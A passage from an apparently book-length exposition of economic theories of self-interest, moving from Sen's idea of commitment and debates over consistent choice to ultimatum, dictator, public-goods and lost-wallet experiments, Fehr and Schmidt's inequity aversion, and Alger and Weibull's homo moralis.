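Sen uses this story to distinguish sympathy from commitment. Suppose A gets 10 units of pleasure from eating the large apple and 6 from the small one, while B, who is hungrier, gets 20 and 8. Suppose also that A feels half of B's pleasure. If A eats the small apple and B the large one, A's total is 6 + 10 = 16. If they swap, it is 10 + 4 = 14. A would then have taken the small apple out of sympathy, and he loses nothing when B takes the large one. Since A is angry, his choice probably would not have come from sympathy. He would have taken the small apple because he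 thought it the decent thing to do, while wishing he could have the large one.

Geoffrey Brennan, who defended using the selfish model to write constitutions, doubted that the story shows what Sen intended. Peacock, who reports this doubt, reads A as following a norm and suggests that commitment is connected with "agent relativity", the idea that a reason for acting can depend on whose act it is. A's rule forbids him to grab the large apple but doesn't require him to be pleased when somebody else does.

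On this reading, A is complaining both that he has the apple he likes less and that B has broken a rule A would have kept. A might have been just as cross if the apples had been the same size and B had snatched one without waiting to be asked. The story therefore shows that A cares about more than his pleasure in the apples, but it does not quite prove that he would have acted against his overall preferences.

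### Where commitment matters to economists

Sen conceded that commitment probably plays little part in ordinary shopping, apart from cases like boycotts of South African avocados. He thought it mattered much more for goods that people share, such as a park or street lighting.

Suppose a street lamp costs £300 and each of ten households would gain £40 from it. The council asks each household how much it would gain, builds the lamp if the answers add up to at least £300, and divides the cost in proportion to the answers. If all are honest, each pays £30. A household that says £10 while the rest are honest still gets the lamp and pays only about £8. If every household reasons this way and says £10, the answers add up to £100 and the council doesn't build the lamp.

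By the 1970s economists had designed payment schemes to make honesty profitable. Sen asked whether people are really so dishonest without them. He imagined a stranger who asks the way to the railway station. A local man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and see whether it contains anything valuable. Sen agreed with the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen that no society could survive without some norms of conduct, and that it needs them most where behaving well brings no economic reward.

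Sen similarly argued that because an employer cannot watch everything workers do, every economic system relies on people who work properly without calculating what each effort will earn them. He thought motivation at work had a good deal to do with Britain's economic troubles at the time, though he gave no measurements. Commitment need not be admirable. For example, rival firms that keep their prices high without a written agreement may rely on trust and a sense of obligation to one another, at their customers' expense.

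### Ranking the rankings

After arguing that people act on commitments, Sen turned to what the theory would need to describe such people. He thought economists attribute too little structure to people's minds, though critics often complain that they attribute too much. A person in the theory has one ranking, which has to represent his interests, what he thinks he should do and what he actually does. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", and that the purely economic man is "close to being a social moron".

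John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, had already given each person two rankings, a "subjective" one and an "ethical" one for judging society impartially. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes Sen's objection that this pair gives no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict. The pair also has no obvious place for loyalty to a neighbourhood or a class, which is neither impartial nor a matter of one's own welfare.

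Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Suppose Olga has a free Saturday and can visit an aunt she is fond of, sort clothes at a shelter for flood victims, or read at home. The table uses Sen's letters, but the example of Olga is not his.

| Ranking | What it records | Olga's order |
|---|---|---|
| M | What she thinks is morally best | Shelter, visit, read |
| C | What she would actually choose | Visit, shelter, read |
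| A | Her own welfare, including what she feels for others | Visit, read, shelter |
| B | Her own welfare, leaving out what she feels for others | Read, visit, shelter |

A moral system may put these four rankings in the order M, C, A, B. By that standard Olga behaves better than someone who pursues only her own welfare, though not as well as she might. Her commitment appears in the difference between C and A, because when the aunt is away, Olga goes to the shelter although she would be happier reading.

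An observer who saw only Olga's choices could work out at most ranking C. If he assumed that C reflected her welfare, he would conclude that she enjoys sorting clothes more than reading. To learn the other rankings he would have to ask her, and Sen thought economists should accept introspection and discussion as evidence. He also thought the same device could describe a smoker who wishes he did not like smoking, by ranking his actual tastes below the ones he would like to have.

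A moral ranking of Olga's rankings lets us describe her conflict, but we can't use it to predict which ranking she will follow on Saturday. Sen acknowledged that his scheme was a structure and not yet a theory.

Sen came closest to a prediction with the prisoner's dilemma. In Ann and Bob's game, Ann may ask what preferences she would like Bob to have and then, in a roughly Kantian spirit, consider having them herself. If both act as if they liked joint cooperation best, and each expects the other to do so, both cooperate and get $3 each, instead of the $1 each would get if both defected. Judged by their true preferences, both do better than if they had acted on those preferences.

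Binmore would reply that if Ann cooperates, the ranking she acts on is her utility, and her supposed true ranking has no role in the game. That is correct on his definition of utility. But Ann still has a reason to say that the $5 for defecting alone would have suited her better, and the fact that she gave it up cannot be represented in a theory with only one ranking.

### Is a committed person irrational?

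Sen argued that people can act from commitment without being irrational. Olga's choices are consistent, and they look irrational only if being rational means serving one's own interests with every act. Sen found three separate assumptions in that idea: that acts should be judged only by their consequences, that we should judge each act separately rather than judge general rules, and that only consequences for the person acting count. A promise-keeper may have good reasons to reject any of the three.

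Sen quoted Henry Sidgwick, who argued that egoism needs a defence just as utilitarianism does. If we may ask a utilitarian why he should give up his happiness for someone else's, we may also ask an egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. The egoist, too, has to give a reason for caring about feelings he does not have now.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* observes that when economists find people departing from the standard models, they often infer that those people are behaving irrationally. If someone departs from a model by sharing money with a stranger, that inference depends on assuming that sharing is unreasonable.

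### The diner, the guest and the last apple

In 1977 Sen still accepted consistency as a weak kind of rationality. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

One requirement of consistency is that removing an option a person did not choose should not change the choice. If a person picks steak from a menu of three dishes, and the restaurant then runs out of one of the others, the person should still pick steak. Anyone who always chooses the top item in one strict ranking will meet this requirement, but the three people described next do not.

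| Person | Options | Choice | Added option | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner in an unfamiliar restaurant | Salmon or steak | Salmon | Frog legs | Steak |
| Guest of a distant acquaintance | Tea or going home | Tea | Cocaine | Going home |
| Polite eater | The last apple or nothing | Nothing | Another apple | An apple |

The diner comes from *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He detests frog legs, but when the waiter mentions them he infers that the kitchen is good and that it is safe to order steak. In Sen's example, the guest learns something alarming about the host. Both choices are sensible because the chooser has learned something from the menu. Luce and Raiffa concluded that their own version of the requirement should apply only when a new option gives the chooser no new information.

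Another of Sen's examples, the polite eater, is harder for the theory to handle. He wants an apple but follows a rule against taking the last one, so he takes one when there are two and none when there is only one. He learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of the second. His choices therefore violate the consistency requirement even if it is limited to menus that give the chooser no new information about the options.

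Sen's underlying argument is about the word "consistent". Two statements can contradict each other just by what they assert. Choosing salmon on one occasion and steak on another asserts nothing, so the two choices can conflict only given what the diner is trying to do. They are consistent if he is trying to eat well, but not if he ranks dishes by taste and is certain how each will be cooked.

### "You have misdescribed the options"

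Defenders of consistency reply that the examples leave out features that matter to the people choosing. The diner first compared salmon and steak from an unknown kitchen, and then from a kitchen that can cook frog legs, so his options were different the second time. The polite eater turned down "the last apple" and accepted "an apple that leaves one for somebody else". When the options are described in full, both people have stable rankings.

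The reply is right about these people, but, as with Hausman's Jack, if it could be used without limit, consistency would rule out nothing. Three dishes give three menus of two and one menu of three, so a person can pick one dish from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only six of these patterns fit a strict ranking of the dishes, because three dishes can be ranked in only six ways, so consistency rules out the other 18. Suppose instead that every dish counts as a different option on each menu, so that "steak when frog legs are available" is never the same option as "steak when they are not". Then no option appears on more than one menu, and all 24 patterns are consistent.

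Broome's rule would stop this by counting only differences that it is rational to care about. So would a rule that counts a difference only if the person cares about it. Either rule requires the economist to consider something besides the person's choices, as Sen argued economists must.

But economists can still test a description that refers to a real reason, because it also predicts other choices. If the diner changed his mind because of the kitchen, he should also order steak when a friend recommends the restaurant and there are no frog legs. If the eater's rule is about leaving some for others, he should take the last apple once he hears that there is a full bowl in the next room. If economists redescribe the options without checking predictions like these, they protect the theory but learn nothing about the chooser.

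### Hausman's overall ranking

Daniel Hausman accepts that people act from duty but denies that they thereby act against their preferences. On his account, Bonnie preferred to stay at home because she had promised to babysit. Olga's sense of duty likewise shapes her preference, so she prefers the shelter to reading.

This dispute is partly about the word "preference". Sen said he had no strong views on its correct use, and asked only that economists not use it for both choice and welfare at once. Hausman's usage meets that condition, since he does not infer that Olga is better off at the shelter. It also keeps a simple account of action, in which an overall ranking and beliefs together explain a choice.

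A ranking can include a duty that no amount of money would make up for breaking. Suppose that a witness will not lie for any bribe, but otherwise prefers more money to less. Let an outcome in which he has m pounds score 1 + m/(1 + m) if he told the truth and m/(1 + m) if he lied. The fraction is always less than 1, so every honest outcome scores higher than every dishonest one, however large the bribe. These scores give him a utility function as well behaved as that of someone who cares only about money.

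Duty in itself therefore does not defeat the consistency model. But in Hausman's answer, the ranking is no longer about goods. It has to include who did what, what they had promised and which other options they turned down, and an economist cannot learn those things from a list of purchases.

### Acting on somebody else's goal

Sen later made a stronger claim. He had come to think that the idea of a self-interested person combines three assumptions.

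- A person's welfare depends only on his or her own consumption. Sympathy violates this.
- A person's only goal is his or her own welfare. Someone who gives to famine relief at a real personal cost violates this.
- Each of a person's choices serves that person's own goals, whatever they are. Sen thought that people can violate this too.

Most economists who defend neutrality about ends would happily drop the first two assumptions, but dropping the third is more radical. Sen held that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish.

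In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gives the example of a passenger enjoying the sunshine in a window seat. Her neighbour asks her to pull down the blind so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is silly and a waste of his time, but she pulls the blind down. Sen would say that she has let him pursue his goal without making it hers.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), finds this hard to understand. On the usual philosophical account, people who act are trying to bring about something they want, given what they believe. If the passenger reaches for the blind, she wants it down, even if only because he asked. Pettit suspects that Sen thinks of people's goals as a fixed, orderly set. What Sen calls commitment would then be forming a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first.

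Ann Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* turns the worry into a dilemma. If the passenger's commitment moves her from outside, the act is not really hers, and if it moves her from inside, it is one of her own goals. Cudd tries to avoid both conclusions by proposing what she calls tacit commitments, which regulate what people do without their being aware of them. A passenger with good manners might reach for the blind without adopting any aim. This is a believable account of habit and manners, but it fits less well when people think hard before doing their duty, as a witness might before refusing a bribe.

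In *Plural Action* (2009), Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by looking at what people do together. Two neighbours carrying a piano upstairs (the example is not Schmid's) have a joint goal, so neither is simply pursuing a goal of his own. This gives Sen's claim a clear sense, and would have helped Robbins with the artisans who build their own meeting-house. But it does not help with the passenger, who has no joint project with the man playing the game.

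Pettit seems to be right about the single act, since the passenger does want the blind down when she reaches for it, but Sen's point still matters. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on Sen, explains that Sen refuses to read a goal into everything a person does, and that Sen's account of such choices closely resembles his earlier account of people who act on an as-if ranking. If the passenger always lowers the blind when somebody asks politely, her choices will fit a ranking in which she seems to care about her neighbours' computer games, even though she doesn't.

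The self-interest model leaves out commitment, but economists can add it, as Edgeworth added sympathy. The consistency model can also accommodate commitment if it describes options by more than goods and money. Sen has shown that one ranking cannot both describe committed choices and measure the chooser's welfare, and that her past choices may not contain what an economist needs to know. He has not shown that committed choices fit no single ranking.

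Suppose an economist has watched the passenger keep her blind up on twenty flights. He predicts that she will keep it up on the next one, but she lowers it because, for the first time, somebody asks her to. He can add "somebody asked" to the description of the options, but he could not have learned from her twenty earlier choices that asking would matter. He would have learned it sooner by knowing what people on aeroplanes think they owe one another.

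## Laboratory tests of self-interest, from 1982

Economists who observe everyday behaviour see only the situations people happen to meet. In a laboratory, they can create the situation they want to study and pay people according to what they do in it. Stigler had almost no evidence of this kind when he predicted that self-interest would usually win, but economists soon began to collect it.

### Take it or leave it

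In 1977 Werner Güth, who had just become a professor in Cologne, received 1,000 marks to run experiments. He spent part of it on the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) described in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything.

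A responder who cares only about her own money will accept a penny, because a penny is more than nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer a penny.

Falk gives the results in the lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*. Twenty-one proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Seven offered half, the most common offer, and the average offer was 37%. When the players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

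Economists have since repeated the game in many countries. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) report that proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and that responders almost always accept such offers but reject most offers below 20%.

The rejections are stronger evidence against the self-interest model than the offers. A selfish proposer may offer half because he is afraid of getting nothing, but a responder has no selfish reason to turn down £2. A wish for both players to do well might explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain a rejection, which leaves both with nothing. Güth and Kocher conclude that the game refutes the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not rationality in a broader sense. A responder who would rather both players get nothing than take £2 and leave the proposer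 £8 violates neither completeness nor transitivity.

Lisa Cameron tested whether higher stakes make responders in the ultimatum game more willing to accept low offers. She ran the game in Indonesia with sums of up to 200,000 rupiah, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put at three months' income for the players. Of the 37 proposers dividing that sum, 57% offered between 40% and 50% of it, and only 5% offered less than a fifth. Falk reports that rejections did not depend on the size of the stakes. In an American experiment with $100 to divide, some responders turned down as much as $30.

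### Fifteen small societies

Most of these players were students. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists took the ultimatum game to fifteen small societies of hunters, herders and farmers, usually with about a day's wages or more at stake. They published the results in 2001. Falk's slides list the offers by group, and a few of them show the range.

| People | Average offer | Offers rejected |
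|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |

The Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia, offered 58% on average. No society's average offer came close to the penny that the self-interest model predicts.

But the model fails in different ways in different places. Machiguenga responders behaved much as it predicts, accepting nine of the ten offers of a fifth or less, but the proposers gave away more than they had to. Gnau responders departed from it, and seven of the ten offers they rejected were above a fifth.

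Henrich and colleagues found that offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where they relied more on cooperation outside the family to make a living. This correlation does not show that trading makes people more generous. The consistency model is compatible with every result in the table, but it could not have predicted any of them.

### Giving with nothing to fear

To find out how much of a proposer's generosity comes from fear of rejection, economists removed the responder's option to refuse. In the resulting dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other has to accept it. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994, using sums of $5 and $10. Fehr and Schmidt report that about 20% of the dictators gave nothing, another 20% gave half, and the rest gave something in between. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of many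 such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something, and that dictators gave 28.3% of the money on average.

Proposers in ultimatum games offer around 40% of the money, and fear of rejection seems to explain part of their generosity. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found a starker result in a game where the responder could refuse her own share but could not reduce the proposer's. Falk reports that in the last five rounds every proposer made the offer that the self-interest model predicts, so people may learn to keep the money when they are safe from retaliation.

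### Giving at different prices

A single gift of $2 refutes the claim that a dictator cares only about his own money, but it doesn't show whether his choices are consistent. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002) by varying the price of giving.

The experimenters recruited 176 students from economics courses and asked each of them to divide tokens with an anonymous student. In one problem, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to him if he kept it and 1 point to the other student if he passed it on. In another, these values were reversed. Each student solved eight problems, and one of the five groups solved three more. A point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters paid each student for one problem picked at random, and students in the first four groups earned $9.60 on average.

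The students passed an average of 12.8 of the 40 tokens when a token was worth three times as much to the other person as to themselves, and 8 when it was worth a third as much.

Forty students, or 22.7%, always kept everything, as the self-interest model predicts. Twenty-five always gave both people the same amount. Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more points for it, which makes the total as large as possible. The others fell between these types, and the largest group of them was closest to the selfish type. In all, 47% of the students were selfish or closer to selfish than to either other type.

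The choices of 158 of the 176 students also passed GARP, which tests whether one stable ranking could have produced them. Of the 18 students who failed, 14 would have passed with a tiny change in their choices, and only three were far outside the usual margin for error. To check whether the test was too easy, Andreoni and Miller had a computer simulate people who chose at random. On eight problems 78% of them failed, and on eleven problems 95% failed.

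The experiment refutes the self-interest model for more than three-quarters of the students and supports the consistency model for nearly all of them. Andreoni and Miller also estimated utility functions for the students and used them to predict the results of other studies, with some success. These predictions answer Stigler's worry about tautology better than any definition does, because they could have been wrong.

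In a further test, Andreoni and Miller had students choose how much every token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. A student might hold 10 tokens and the other person 130, and a lower value left both with less money. They concluded that 23% of the students in this part, like the responders who reject low offers, would sometimes give up money to reduce somebody else's. Such people can have a stable ranking of outcomes, but they violate GARP's assumption that people always prefer more money for both.

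### Who is watching

Dictators may give because an experimenter will see what they do. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith ran the game so that players knew the experimenter could not see their individual decisions. About 70% then gave nothing, and hardly anyone gave more than 30% of the money. Falk wonders whether such elaborate secrecy creates its own experimenter effect, since players may take it as a hint that they are expected to be greedy.

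Some departures from self-interest persist when choices are secret. Andreoni and Miller's students put their forms in blank envelopes, which helpers shuffled and took to another room, and the assistant who handed out the payments did not know what was in them. Most of the students still gave something. Bolton and Zwick also found that hiding decisions from the experimenter made little difference in the ultimatum game. The objection that subjects act this way because they are being watched is therefore serious for gifts in the dictator game but weak for rejected offers.

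Experimenters can also push people towards selfishness. In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested a longer game in which a responder who rejected a share of 100 pence could propose a division of 25 pence. Since she could expect to get nearly all of the 25, a selfish proposer should offer her about that much. In the first game, the most common offer was 50 pence. When the responders then became proposers, the most common offer was 25, which seemed to support the self-interest model. But the experimenters had written in the instructions, in capital letters, that players would be "doing us a favour" by maximising their winnings.

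Güth and Reinhard Tietz replied by varying how much of the money remained after a rejection. The self-interest model predicted an offer of about 10% when a tenth remained and about 90% when nine-tenths remained. The average offer was between 24% and 41% in every trial.

Players may also share more freely because the experimenter gave them the money. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, they saw hardly any equal splits. Proposers offered about a third, in line with having paid twice as much for their role as responders had for theirs. These offers still contradict the self-interest model, but they show that people's idea of a fair share depends on how they got the money.

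### When taking is allowed

John List raised the most far-reaching objection in 2007. He gave every player $5 and each dictator another $5 that the dictator could share, and about 70% of dictators gave something. The proportion who gave was 35% when dictators could also take $1 from the other player, and 10% when they could take all $5. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect in 2008.

Engel's survey found that allowing people to take money from the other player made no significant difference. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014. Most of it held up, but they found that the option to take had a large and statistically significant effect.

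Many dictators still took less than they could, so List's results do not restore the self-interest model. They also pose a problem for the consistency model. Suppose a dictator gives $1 when he cannot take anything, but neither gives nor takes when he is allowed to take $1. He could have given $1 or nothing in both cases, so no fixed ranking of how much money each person ends up with fits both choices. Taking the dollar would not have been a contradiction, because that option was new.

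A dictator who gives less once he is also allowed to take money resembles Sen's polite eater, whose choice of an apple depended on what else was in the bowl. Giving nothing is the meanest thing he can do in the ordinary dictator game, but it looks almost decent when he could have taken money instead. An economist can keep the model of consistent preferences by including the possibility of taking in the description of the options, but then the amounts of money no longer fully describe them. Andreoni and Miller's students never had the chance to take, so their choices may be reliably consistent only within one kind of situation. Andreoni and Miller left the question of how preferences shift with the setting to later work.

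### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn and colleagues ran an experiment outside the laboratory, published in 2019. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The people at the front desk did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to please an experimenter.

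About 40% of people contacted the owner of a lost wallet without money, and 51% contacted the owner of one with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. If people cared only about money, they would be less likely to contact the owner when the wallet held cash. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets with about $94. The reporting rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger.

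A clerk may have feared trouble if $94 went missing, so a selfish motive remains possible. But most of the wallets also held a key, which is useful only to the owner, and leaving it out reduced reporting by about nine percentage points, so concern for the owner seems to be part of the explanation. These results are nearly the reverse of what Stigler recalled from his envelope experiment, where finders kept most of the money.

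### Markets where selfishness predicts well

Vernon Smith had meanwhile shown how well the self-interest model can work. In experiments published from 1962 onwards, he gave each buyer a private value for an imaginary good and each seller a private cost. In an invented example, a buyer with a value of £10 who paid £7 would earn £3. If five buyers had values of £10, £9, £8, £7 and £6, and five sellers had costs of £4, £5, £6, £7 and £8, supply would match demand at £7. Smith's traders called out bids and offers knowing only their own values or costs, and their prices soon settled near the one that theory predicts. He shared the Nobel prize in 2002.

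Fehr and Schmidt report that prices in market experiments reach the competitive level within a few rounds, even when one side gets nearly all the gain. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues compared a market with the ultimatum game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. In the market, nine proposers each made an offer to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. With $10 to divide, a selfish proposer should keep outbidding the others until almost nothing is left for him. In all four cities, the responder was getting virtually all the money after five or six rounds. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the most common offers in the same cities were still between 40% and 50% after ten rounds.

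Competition can also favor the proposer. In a French experiment, one proposer offered a share of 50 francs to several responders, any one of whom could take it. By the fifth round, 71% of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

### A dislike of unequal shares

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wanted a single theory of why people seem fair in one game and ruthless in another. They kept the assumption of consistency and changed what people want. If player i gets xᵢ and player j gets xⱼ, then i's utility is

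Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The number α measures how much i dislikes having less than j, and β how much i dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no greater than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. If both are 0, i fits the self-interest model. With more players, i compares himself with each of the others and averages the results.

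The formula implies that a responder will reject offers below a certain share. Let the sum to be divided be 1 and her share s, where s is less than a half.

1. If she rejects, both players get 0, and her utility is 0.
2. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s. Her utility is s − α(1 − 2s).
3. She accepts if this is at least 0, which means that s(1 + 2α) ≥ α.
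4. So she rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%. If she is offered £2 out of £10, she would be £6 behind and her utility would be 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she would rather get nothing. If she is offered £3, her utility would be 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she accepts.

Fehr and Schmidt then chose a mixture of people that roughly matched the ultimatum experiments. The last two columns of the table, derived from their numbers, show what happens to a proposer who has £10 to divide and cares only about his own money.

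| Share of people | α | Lowest acceptable offer | Responders who accept that offer | Selfish proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Almost nothing | 30% | £3.00 |
| 30% | 0.5 | £2.50 | 60% | £4.50 |
| 30% | 1 | £3.33 | 90% | £6.00 |
| 10% | 4 | £4.44 | 100% | £5.56 |

His best offer is a third. Someone who looked only at his offer might take him for a fairly generous man.

The same formula explains why fair-minded people bid as selfish ones do in the market with nine proposers. Suppose the best offer so far is £6 and Ann has α = 1 and β = 0.6. If she loses, she gets nothing, the responder gets £6 and the winner gets £4, so her utility is −(6 + 4)/9, or about −1.1. If she offers £6.10 and wins, she gets £3.90, which is £2.20 less than the responder gets and £3.90 more than each of the other eight proposers gets, so her utility is about 1.6. She cannot make the outcome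 equal, so she is better off winning. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder ends up with everything whatever values of α and β the players have.

Accurate predictions of market prices are therefore poor evidence that traders are selfish. Dufwenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large markets by a different method.

The theory predicts behavior in the dictator game poorly. It implies that a dictator gives half if his β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, but most of Forsythe's dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster as the gap widens. This solves the problem but makes the formula more complicated.

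### The common pot

Public goods games test self-interest in groups. In a typical version, each of four players has some money and can put any amount of it into a common pot. Every pound in the pot pays 50p to each of the four. If all four put in £10, each gets £20 back. But a player gets back only 50p of each pound of their own that they put in, so a selfish player puts in nothing.

In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. Binmore and Shaked (2010) questioned Fehr and Schmidt's interpretation of such data in *Experimental economics* and in a rejoinder to their critics. They noted in the rejoinder that slightly less than half of inexperienced players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and around 90% do so after about ten trials.

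Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain why people hold back once they understand the game, even if many of them are not selfish. If the other three players put in everything, a player who holds back a pound gains 50p but moves £1 ahead of each of them, so he contributes only if his β is more than 0.5. By Fehr and Schmidt's numbers, 40% of people have a β that high, so only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of groups of four consist entirely of such people. One player who always holds back is enough to make the other three hold back too, because they dislike being exploited.

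These two explanations predict different things when players can punish one another. Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce their earnings. Selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round, so they would have no reason to fear punishment then. Yet in groups that stayed together throughout, roughly 80% of players contributed everything in that round. Contributions were lower when players met strangers each time. The self-interest model cannot explain why anyone pays to punish in the last round.

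### Predicted or fitted?

The argument over Fehr and Schmidt's theory grew unusually heated. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, thanked ten friends for moderating his "excessively outraged tone", and emailed the pamphlet to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked later used the theory as a case study in how experimental economists overstate their results. They complained that Fehr and Schmidt changed its parameters when explaining new data.

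In three later papers on contracts, Fehr and Schmidt changed their original numbers, assuming that 60% of people are selfish and that 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6. This lowers the predicted share of responders who would reject an offer of a fifth of the money from 70% to 40%.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that solving games with four types of people was very tedious, and that they had used the same simplified mixture in all three papers. They had never said that the ultimatum data led to only one set of numbers, and had called their original comparison "rather crude". In one of the contract experiments, the simplified model gave an average wage of 15.0, the same as the observed average, and an average effort of 5.4, against an observed 5.2. It gave an average bonus of 6.2, against an observed 10.4.

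As an alternative explanation, Binmore and Shaked thought that people bring various social norms into the laboratory, and that the way an experimenter presents a game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt also objected to this, arguing that anyone who can choose the norm after seeing the results can explain anything. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called Binmore and Shaked's critique "deeply flawed".

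The charge of fitting is fair for the public goods calculation, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the mixture it depends on, but not for the market result, which holds for every mixture. Even there, the theory accounted for known facts, since Roth and colleagues had published their experiment eight years earlier. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a stricter test, estimating α and β for each person in one game and seeing whether the estimates predict what that person does in another. Economists who had the same people play several games found that the theory predicts averages reasonably well and individuals less well.

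Neither side defended the self-interest model. Binmore and Shaked wrote that social preferences and norms are real and that economists had neglected them for too long.

### What if everyone did that?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed another kind of unselfish person in 2013, and called him *homo moralis*. He asks what would happen if others acted as he does. Write π(x, y) for the payoff to someone who does x while the other person does y. Homo moralis maximises

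(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where κ, his degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. If κ is 0 he is *Homo economicus*, and if it is 1 he follows Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only in ways he could want everybody to act. He does not believe that others will copy him. He only gives some weight to the thought.

If Ann expects Bob to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3 to her whatever her κ. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, where the second term is κ times the $1 she would get if both defected. She cooperates if κ is at least a half. If she expects Bob to defect, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if κ is at least one-third. With κ at 0.4, she would cooperate if she expected Bob to defect but not if she expected him to cooperate, the opposite of what someone who reciprocates would do.

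In the dictator game she is much harder to tell from an altruist. Suppose that Ann must choose a rule for dividing 100 coconuts before she knows whether she will be the dictator, and that her pleasure is the square root of what she gets. She chooses the gift y that maximises √(100 − y) + κ√y, which is Edgeworth's formula for a sympathetic Crusoe with κ in place of λ. If κ is one half, she gives 20 coconuts, the same as an altruist who gives the other person's pleasure half the weight of her own.

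This kind of morality also cannot explain a rejected offer. Refusing £2 costs Ann money if Bob is greedy and gains her nothing if Bob behaves as she does, so homo moralis takes the £2. Economists therefore estimate κ together with the kind of motive Fehr and Schmidt proposed. Boris van Leeuwen and Alger did this in 2024 with games played for money, and found that their subjects were mainly of two types, one combining Kantian morality with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite.

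One recent application is *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026), which studies how a government should tax polluting goods when buyers are moral. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a flight does £40 of damage to the environment and that all passengers have a κ of one quarter. A passenger who gives no thought to where the tax goes buys a ticket only if the flight is worth at least £10 more to her than the price, because she already takes a quarter of the damage into account. The best tax is therefore the remaining £30.

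The answer changes if she knows the government returns the revenue to everybody. With a tax of £40, if others also flew, each flight would add £40 of damage and £40 of revenue to share out. The two cancel, so she buys whenever the flight is worth more to her than it costs, as a selfish passenger would, and the best tax is the full £40. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in which many people in Canada and Switzerland did not know they were receiving rebates from a carbon tax. If some passengers know and others do not, no single tax leads both groups to the right decision.

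## Whether teaching and applying the self-interest model changes behaviour

Economists can use the consistency model to describe buyers who are fair-minded, spiteful or moral. But most people never see those versions. They learn about economic man in a first-year course, or live under fines and bonuses that officials designed for self-interested people. If they encounter only the selfish version and it changes how they behave, the underlying theory's neutrality about ends does little to help them.

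### The rational agent in textbooks

Jones (2021), in *The Concept of Rationality in Introductory Economics Textbooks*, compared six introductory textbooks used in Britain. He found that they largely ignore rationality as consistency and disagree about what to put in its place. Begg and his co-authors include self-interest and full information in their definition of "rational". Lipsey and Chrystal, and the CORE project's free online textbook, do without the concept and state as fact in their opening chapters that people are self-interested, respond to incentives and maximise. Sloman and his co-authors come closest to neutrality about ends. Their rational person weighs benefits against costs and "successfully maximises their objective", whatever that is.

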